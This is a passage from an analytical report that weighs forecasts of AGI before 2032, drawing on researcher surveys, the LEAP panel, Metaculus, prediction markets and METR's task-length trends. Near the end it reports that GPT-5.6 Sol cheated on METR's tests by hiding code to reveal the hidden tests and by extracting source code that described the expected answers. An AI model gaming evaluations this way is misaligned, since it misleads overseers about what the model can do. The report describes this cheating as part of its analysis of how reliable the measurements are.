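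If both curves have the constant-chance form, the chance before 2032 is about 28% in one group and 15% in the other, so wording alone can nearly double the figure. But wording cannot explain the shift since 2022, because even the longer estimate, 34 years, was shorter than the earlier survey's combined estimate of 37 years.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much larger, at 69 years in 2023 and more in both earlier surveys. Respondents were again assigned questions at random. *Thousands of AI Authors* calls the gap surprising and offers no firm explanation, and Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the fourth survey still find it unclear why the gap is so large. Several possible explanations have different implications for how far to trust the answers.

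If the gap comes only from wording, many respondents probably had no settled view and formed one as they answered. In that case neither date deserves much weight on its own, and averaging them would not help, because there is no reason to think the correct date lies between them.

The order of the questions may also have had an effect. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents who got the HLMI question did none of this. If the exercise made people notice real obstacles, the HLMI date is too early because those who answered it overlooked them. If it made people focus too much on one job that is hard to automate, the occupation date is too late. An experiment that put the same exercise before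 both questions would help show which explanation is right.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would not suffer a major disruption, so the HLMI date is a conditional forecast. But this difference can explain only a small part of the gap. The occupation answers imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2047, against 50% for HLMI. To explain the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI by then at about two in three, and few AI researchers can have been that pessimistic.

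Finally, respondents who took "task" to mean something smaller than an occupation could sincerely believe that machines would master every task in an occupation long before they could do the whole job. The HLMI date would then be misleadingly early for anyone who wants to know when AI could replace workers. But this reading is hard to reconcile with the definition, because running a project for a year is also a task.

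A separate question in the 2023 survey gives some support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward without acceleration gave a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for occupations. The support is modest because a researcher's own area may be easier than the rest.

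The HLMI date is therefore the better guide to AGI, but it could be wrong by decades. We can be much more confident that researchers thought AGI was unlikely before 2032 than in any exact probability, because in 2023 they put the chance well under 50% in every version of the question.

### An older poll and an old joke

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom conducted the best-known survey before the AI Impacts series, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than the definition AI Impacts later used. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. A straight line between the first two gives roughly a one in three chance by 2032.

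The sample was small and unusual. Müller and Bostrom approached four groups, a total of 549 people, and counted 170 replies.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek association for AI | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

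People at the AGI conferences, many of whom had chosen to work towards AGI, supplied over 40% of the replies and gave the earliest date. The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on their answers. The most cited authors, who are probably the most similar to the people AI Impacts surveys, said 2050.

Müller and Bostrom's results also depend heavily on how the answers are combined. The median year that respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few people named years many centuries away. AI Impacts reduces this problem by averaging probabilities instead of years. A respondent who answers "never" can then lower the average probability by no more than that one person's share of the sample.

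Earlier polls were even smaller or asked looser questions. In 2006, 123 people at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said never. In 2011, 35 people at a conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 2050 for human-level AI. The two audiences were too different for their answers to show a trend.

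In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' estimate of the time until human-level AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 18 years in December 2024, when they gave a date of 2042. If the estimate had stayed at 45 years, the date would have been 2069. The surveys therefore don't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always about 25 years away, a tendency Müller and Bostrom mention as a reason for caution about their own results.

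### The finding about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder, 24 researchers led by the association's president, Francesca Rossi, worked on the report, and 475 people took part in an accompanying survey. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

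In an article about whether superhuman AI is coming soon, Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI. But the survey question did not mention a year, and someone can believe that more computing power and data will not be enough and still expect researchers to find the missing idea by 2029. Many people are working on the weaknesses the panel listed, which include poor long-term planning and the inability to learn continuously.

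The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Respondents had in mind the systems of late 2024 or early 2025. If a later system reaches AGI with better memory and a new way of training, the 76% could all claim to have been right.

Playtech's figures for the Cybernews poll imply that at least 18% of respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough but still expected it before the end of 2031. Playtech reports that 52.4% gave the first answer and 66% gave the second, which adds up to 118.4%, so the two groups must overlap.

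### The polls of autumn 2026

Cybernews questioned its 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. Of these researchers, 66% put AGI before the end of 2031, a result that conflicts with the AI Impacts surveys much less than it seems to.

Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The system does not have to do every task, outperform everyone, cost less than a worker or have a body. Respondents' answers differed by standard, with 22.3% saying they thought AGI already existed and only 5.9% saying the same of superintelligence.

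The 66% is also a head count of researchers who expect AGI by 2031, which is different from a 66% chance of AGI by 2031. A researcher who thinks AGI slightly more likely than not by then counts the same as one who is certain of it, whereas the AI Impacts method would give the certain one about twice the weight. The head count also doesn't show how likely the remaining third think AGI is by 2031, apart from the 3.9% who thought AGI impossible. Many of the others might still give it a 20% or 30% chance.

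Finally, the poll is 22 months newer than the fourth AI Impacts survey, and much happened in AI during that time. Nobody can say how much of the difference comes from time and how much from the easier definition, because no survey has included both questions. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the small sample would give a margin of error of about nine points, so the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 75%. A self-selected sample could be further off. The poll is reasonable evidence that many researchers now expect some form of AGI before 2032, but it is too weak to establish that most do.

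*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is probably the Cybernews poll again. Playtech reported that nearly four in ten wanted to slow development, and those who wanted to stop it could make up the rest of the majority. The finding is about what researchers want and has no direct bearing on when they expect AGI, though it might affect the date if governments or companies took the advice.

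### Who answers, and how much do they know?

A survey could mislead if the people who reply differ from those who don't. AI Impacts compared 369 people who answered its 2023 survey with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. These differences don't seem to have distorted the HLMI date much, since citation counts and years in the field had no significant effect on the answers.

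Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part. Correcting for this lower participation would make the survey's estimated date perhaps a year earlier.

The shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies is harder to correct for. Many employees are never invited, and people in industry seem less willing to reply when they are. These employees may know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. But they also work for companies whose value depends on AGI arriving soon, and people who doubt that it will are less likely to join. Including more of them would probably make the estimated date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

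Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This eases concerns about bias, because campaigners and enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but it raises doubts about the quality of the answers. The median respondent spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey, which also covered the social effects of AI and the risk of human extinction. AI Impacts excluded answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later years. These answers are inconsistent, since anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043.

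*Thousands of AI Authors* acknowledges that experts have often forecast poorly in their own fields, and that its respondents' answers differ too much for all of them to be close to the truth. AI Impacts says in its summary of the survey that individuals "disagreed a lot".

A large sample helps with some of this, because many independent mistakes cancel out and the average can be better than most of the individual guesses. It does not help with mistakes that everyone shares, such as underestimating a new method or reacting to the form of a question. The 2023 survey has a narrower margin of error than the one before it only because more people replied, not because they agreed more. That margin is small compared with the 17-year gap between the answers to the two forms of the HLMI question.

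A poll of busy researchers who lack forecasting skill is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive before 2032. That lack of skill matters less for learning what researchers expect, since there is no better way to find out than to ask a large number of them. The surveys' main weakness for that purpose is their age, since the last large one closed before 2025 began.

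## What do forecasting panels and prediction platforms say?

Forecasting panels and prediction platforms give more recent estimates than the big surveys, but the two best-known sources disagree widely. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was October 2032. The panel's answers imply a roughly 7% to 10% chance that AGI arrives before 2032, while the Metaculus forecasts imply about 45%.

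### Who sits on the expert panel

The institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of those from industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

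The institute invited experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, but those who replied differed from the invited group. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who replied. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied. The institute corrects for this by raking, which weights the answers so that the respondents resemble the invited group in age, education, employer and several other traits. The correction barely changed the results, which suggests that differences in these traits had little effect, but raking cannot remove a bias that these traits don't capture, such as a stronger interest in AI among those who replied.

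Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and spend a median of 44 minutes on each, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. They also write down their reasons. For quantities, the institute usually asks forecasters for the values they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

The panel also pays prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that give forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30%, and 0.25 for saying either 10% or 50%. This incentive works only if the question is settled while the prizes are still on offer, and a forecast of AGI in 2050 won't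 be. Murphy and colleagues plan to check whether the people who do well on short-term questions hold different views about the long term.

### The panel's date for AGI

The median date of 2050 comes from the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of this at 80%. Multiplying the conditional probability for each date by 0.8 gives a rough forecast without the condition.

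| Group | Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough chance without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| Experts | 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| Experts | 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | 50% | 40% |

The last column is approximate because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Three invented experts show the problem:

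| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median expert's combined probability is 30%. The error depends on how individual experts' answers to the two questions are paired, which can't be determined from the published medians.

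The institute's summary has no figure for 2032, but its three dates for experts allow an estimate. With *t* as the number of years since the survey, the curve

P(*t*) = 1 − e^(−(*t*/31)^1.43)

passes almost exactly through all three. It gives about 8% by the start of 2032, or 7% without the condition. If the chance were instead the same in every year until 2039, the figures would be 12% and a little under 10%. The curve also puts the unconditional median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not, at about 2057.

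These figures are for a typical expert, and individual experts differ a great deal. For range questions in the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging all the experts' probabilities, as AI Impacts does, could therefore give a noticeably higher chance before 2032.

LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, which AI Impacts includes in HLMI, so the LEAP panel should have given a date earlier than AI Impacts' unconditional median of 2042. It did not, and the wording of its question may help explain why. The definition mentions "every primarily non-physical occupation", and in the AI Impacts surveys, questions that used the word "occupation" produced much later dates than those that used "task". The panel's question also requires other people to recognise AGI, so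 an expert who expects the system in 2040 but expects most people to recognise it in 2043 should answer 2043.

The panel's forecasts of AI's impact have risen somewhat since it began. The first and eighth surveys asked how large that impact would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute's summaries of two later surveys, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, don't give a new date for AGI. The spring estimate predates GPT-6 Astra.

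### The dispute over the progress scenarios

LEAP's best-known result comes from another question, asked in its first survey. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked which description would fit best. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

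Bouchard, the writer who sees "essentially no chance" of AGI by 2032, objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view. Seeing three ambitious descriptions might also have led other respondents to expect more progress, an effect known as anchoring.

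One of LEAP's authors, speaking personally, replied on the same page that the question asked for the best match, so people who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. The instructions also acknowledged that people might disagree with the descriptions. The author said that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author did agree that the results should include the words "best matching".

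The reply deals with the missing option but not with anchoring, since a careful respondent can understand "best matching" perfectly well and still be influenced by the examples. Nobody can tell from one version of the question how large the effect was. A second version with a scenario of stagnation, given to a random half of the panel, would have measured it. (The software part of the slow scenario looked less ambitious by May 2026, when an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model was completing three-hour software tasks with 80% success. The robots are another matter.)

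A different fault proved more serious. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two can differ. Suppose that a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of panelists would recognise it if it came, and 20% would claim to see it even if it didn't. The share she should predict is

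0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

Under the same assumptions, a predicted share of 23% would mean that she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The respondents may not have reasoned this way. One superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many other respondents did too.

The institute corrected the wording. It defended asking about the panel's later opinion because the answers can be checked and rewarded, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's authors, complained that critics had focused on one question when several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. His complaint is fair, but the 23% should not be treated as the probability of any outcome.

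The AGI question largely avoids both faults because it has no scenarios and asks for a year and the probability of an event, rather than a share of votes. The answers still mix panelists' beliefs about AI with their beliefs about what other panelists will say.

### How Metaculus combines its forecasts

For a question about a date, each Metaculus user submits a probability distribution over the possible years. Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th forecast a weight proportional to e^√*n*. The community forecast is the weighted average of these distributions, and the quoted median is the median of that average.

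The formula gives far more weight to recent forecasts. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 100 forecasts carry about 70% of the weight and the newest 200 carry more than 90%. The large number of forecasters is therefore misleading, because most of them have almost no influence on the current date. The date can respond quickly to news, but it also depends on who has forecast recently, so a burst of forecasts from enthusiasts or sceptics can shift it even if nobody has changed their mind.

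Copies of the question about the first general AI system show how the forecast has changed. The last column spreads probability evenly between the published dates. The 2026 copies give only medians, so for that year the column uses the 25% chance by 2029 that Metaculus showed in February.

| Date of copy | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by | Rough chance before 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 22 February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 55% |
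| Metaculus, 9 August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 47% |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 42% |
| Longterm Wiki, 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – | 45% |
| Metaculus question list, 26 July 2026 | – | October 2032 | – | 45% |

The median moved more than three years later during 2025 and then moved earlier by eight or nine months. Much of the overall shift since February 2025 could have happened without any bad news to lower forecasters' confidence. The February forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026. By late July 2026, most of that period had passed without AGI, as Metaculus defines it, so forecasters had to move the probability they had given those months to later years.

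If 22 of the original 100 points were on dates that have now passed, 78 remain, and half of those is 39. The new median is therefore the 61st point (22 + 39) of the old distribution, which falls in late 2032 or 2033. The actual median in July 2026 was October 2032, so the forecasters as a group ended up about where they would have been if they had only removed the dates that had passed.

### The easier question

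The forecast date for "weakly general AI", the easier Metaculus milestone, has moved later more steadily. In December 2024 the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, with a 25% chance by September 2025 and a 75% chance by October 2029. By July 2025 the median was 2 May 2027. It was 11 April 2028 in a spring 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki and 23 August 2028 in the question list of July 2026.

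Over nineteen months, the forecast date moved twenty months later, so the milestone stayed about two years away. AI systems improved greatly in that time, including at mathematics, which is one of the four tests. The date most likely moved because of the question's detailed criteria, since companies have little reason to put a system through a chatbot contest and an old Atari game. Forecasters seem to have learned that a system can be able to meet the criteria long before anyone shows that it does. The later date is therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed.

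The same may be true of the harder question, though to a lesser extent, because the two-hour Turing test and the model car test would take time to arrange.

### Samotsvety and prediction markets

In early 2023, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong competition records, gave AGI a little over a one in four chance by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that could pass a Turing test in which the judge is trying to expose it and the human competitor is in the top 5% and can consult experts. The test is purely intellectual, so it requires no robot, and the system need not be a commercial product. The forecast is more than three years old and predates GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to what the group would say now.

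Prediction markets derive forecasts from trading prices rather than from an average of opinions. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, a market that copies the harder Metaculus question had an expected year of 2036 in April 2026. This is about four years later than the Metaculus median, but the expected year is a mean, which very late dates pull upwards. The two forecasts may therefore differ less than they appear to. The market was also small, so a few traders could have moved its forecast.

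Traders on an even smaller market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76% that the market's creator will not feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that meets the Metaculus criteria. With only a handful of traders, this is weak evidence, but their doubt is reasonable because the criteria include no long projects.

Larger markets with real money would still struggle to price AGI decades ahead, because a bet ties up the stake. Suppose that a contract pays $1 in five years if AGI has arrived, and that a safe investment earns 4% a year. A trader who thinks AGI has a 45% chance should pay only about 37 cents, because 37 cents invested safely would grow to 45. Anyone who reads the price as a probability will then put the chance eight points too low. (A market can avoid this by paying interest on stakes.)

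Pricing errors can also persist because traders earn little by correcting them. If the true chance is 5% and the market price implies 8%, a trader can buy the opposite contract for 92 cents and expect to get back 95 cents on average. That return of about 3% over five years is much less than a safe investment would earn. Traders may also doubt that a dollar will be worth the same to them after AGI, or that the two sides of the bet will agree on whether AGI has arrived.

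### Why the panel and Metaculus are so far apart

The panel's median of 2050 is seventeen or eighteen years later than the Metaculus median. The panel's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, while the Metaculus forecast allows for later arrival, though users consider that unlikely. (In August 2025 they gave a 1.4% chance that AGI would arrive after 2199.) A fairer comparison drops the panel's assumption, which moves its median to about 2057, some 24 years after the Metaculus median.

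The gap between the panel's dates and those on Metaculus has more to do with what the panel asks than with forecasting skill. The panel's superforecasters have measured records, and their date on the same question was 2047, only three years earlier than the experts'. On a narrower milestone, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Panelists therefore expect about twenty years to pass between a good software agent and a system on sale that beats strong professionals in every office occupation at a tolerable cost. The four Metaculus tests don't require most of the progress in between. They do require a robot to assemble a model car, but that may happen long before AI masters the hardest office jobs.

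The forecasters also differ, because the institute selects its experts and adjusts for who replies, while Metaculus users choose the question themselves. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to keep returning to it, and the weighting formula gives more weight to those who returned most recently. The method of combining forecasts probably matters too. Metaculus averages whole distributions, while the panel reports medians, which limit the influence of a minority expecting AGI very soon.

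Some of the gap presumably comes from disagreement about AI itself. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Measuring how much of the gap comes from such disagreement would require the panel to answer the Metaculus question, or Metaculus users to answer the panel's, at about the same time.

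The panel puts the chance of a commercially available AGI before 2032 at 7% to 10%, so "not before 2032" is a fair summary of what its typical expert expects. That estimate may well be too low, since both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The Metaculus forecast gives "not before 2032" much less support, since its 45% chance of AGI by then is close to even.

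## What do trends in task length imply, and can the growth behind them last until 2032?

In May 2026, the best AI system METR had measured could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. If that length keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours between September 2028 and mid-2030. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone falls between June 2029 and October 2031, still before 2032. But a system that passes METR's tests may still fail at ordinary work, and the spending behind the trend cannot grow at its present rate for long.

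### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It describes how difficult a task is for people, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the current procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four, so a slow worker has less effect than on an ordinary average.) For some tasks METR uses an expert's estimate instead.
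2. An AI system makes six separate attempts at each task, generally with the same instructions and tools that the people had. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% as the tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate, 50% or 80%.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from eight to sixteen. It can be written as

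P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls. For Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, the readings were at least 16 hours at 50% and about 3.1 hours at 80%. Treating both as exact gives a *b* of about 0.85 and the following curve.

| Length of task | Chance of success |
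|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

The curve relating task length to success rate is reasonably reliable only in the middle. METR publishes no time horizon for 99% success because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The curve also doesn't show differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's time horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% time horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks a system can do at all.

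### The readings so far

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded 50% readings for five models. The table's last row adds the 50% reading for Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
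| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. The estimated doubling time therefore depends heavily on the starting year.

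METR's later results are harder to place on the same trend line. In June 2026, it could not reliably measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and rating philosophical arguments.

METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its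 staff considered none of the designs useful.

### From 16 hours to a working year

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length at time *t* is

H(*t*) = H₀ × 2^((*t* − *t*₀)/*d*)

where H₀ is the time horizon at the starting date *t*₀ and *d* is the doubling time. To reach 2,000 hours from 16, it has to grow 125-fold. Seven doublings give 128, so it needs slightly fewer than seven. At four months each, that takes 28 months from May 2026, which leads to September 2028. From 3.1 hours, it has to grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings.

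| Starting point, May 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | January 2028 | September 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The 80% crossing comes before 2032 only if the doubling time is no longer than about 7.3 months, which is slightly slower than the average since 2019. The 50% crossing comes before 2032 if the doubling time is under 9.7 months. The starting points are also uncertain. METR's 16 hours is a lower bound, and a chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% reading for Mythos Preview at 4 hours, which would make the 80% dates in the last two columns one to three months earlier.

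We can check whether the trend is holding before 2028. Sarma and colleagues say that if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks, it would be a sign that forecasters with late dates should revise their assumptions. On the current trend, AI would reach a 50% success rate on two-week projects (80 hours of work) between February and September 2027.

### Why a one-year time horizon would not be AGI

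METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, so the task lengths reflect how long a new hire or freelancer would take, rather than someone who has worked on the project for years. Almost all the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and changing goals.

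METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the time horizon for some kind of office work were a hundredth of that for software, it would need 6.6 doublings to make up the difference. That would take more than two years at four months per doubling, or almost four years at seven. The 50% crossing for that work would then fall between late 2030 and spring 2034, which would delay AGI under any definition that covers every office occupation.

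A year-long time horizon could also be more than AGI needs. Few employees work for a year without instructions or feedback, and a manager can break many long projects into shorter pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so its long tasks already exclude work that splits this easily. But a system that could plan a project, do each part and correct its own mistakes might do most office jobs with a time horizon of a few weeks. The 2,000-hour threshold is a convenient marker, and AGI could arrive before or after systems reach it.

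### How much the measurement can bear

The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so an estimate in that range depends on a handful of results. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress if task length doubles every four months. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

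Adding longer tasks requires a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, and a single 2,000-hour task would occupy one person for a year. Nobody is likely to measure a one-year time horizon the way METR measured the early ones, so a claim that AI has reached that horizon will probably rest on estimates.

Cheating makes time-horizon estimates even less certain. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. In one task the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts. METR considered neither figure a reliable measure of the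 model's ability. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours in December 2028 starting from the lower figure, or in June 2027 starting from the higher one.

The choice of success rate affects what the trend implies more than its direction. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and points out that a real engineer may have to oversee projects lasting months or years. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, so higher success rates should follow the same pattern. Even if they do, their time horizons start much shorter. On the curve above, Mythos Preview would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes. A 99% time horizon would then need almost 15 doublings to reach a year, which would take until 2031 if each doubling took four months and until 2035 if each took seven.

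### Tidy tasks and real work

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large part of the knowledge workforce, although the tasks behind it are unrealistic. METR's own research gives this objection some support. The AI systems it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

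OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, gives an internal estimate of how often AI agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the spring, Mythos Preview already succeeded about 80% of the time on METR's three-hour tasks. For real work, however, Naam calculates much shorter 80% time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is a thirty-third of what he gets by extending METR's trend.

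Part of the gap comes from METR's choice of people to time. Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could finish some of METR's tasks in as little as a tenth of the measured time, so a 16-hour task might take an OpenAI researcher who knows the code less than two hours. That could explain much of the gap at 50% success, but it cannot explain the 33-fold gap at 80%.

OpenAI's figures also give a rough growth rate. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) and fitting a logistic curve to each month yields a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grows, from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few for a precise curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range. Still, the result fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly than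 forecast between June and October. The agents seem to be succeeding at more of the long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

If the 80% time horizon for real work was 16 minutes in October 2026, it must double 12.9 times to reach a year. It would get there in early 2031 if it doubled every four months, and in 2034 if it doubled every seven. To get there before 2032, it would have to double at least every 4.9 months, and it has recently been growing far more slowly than that. But researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

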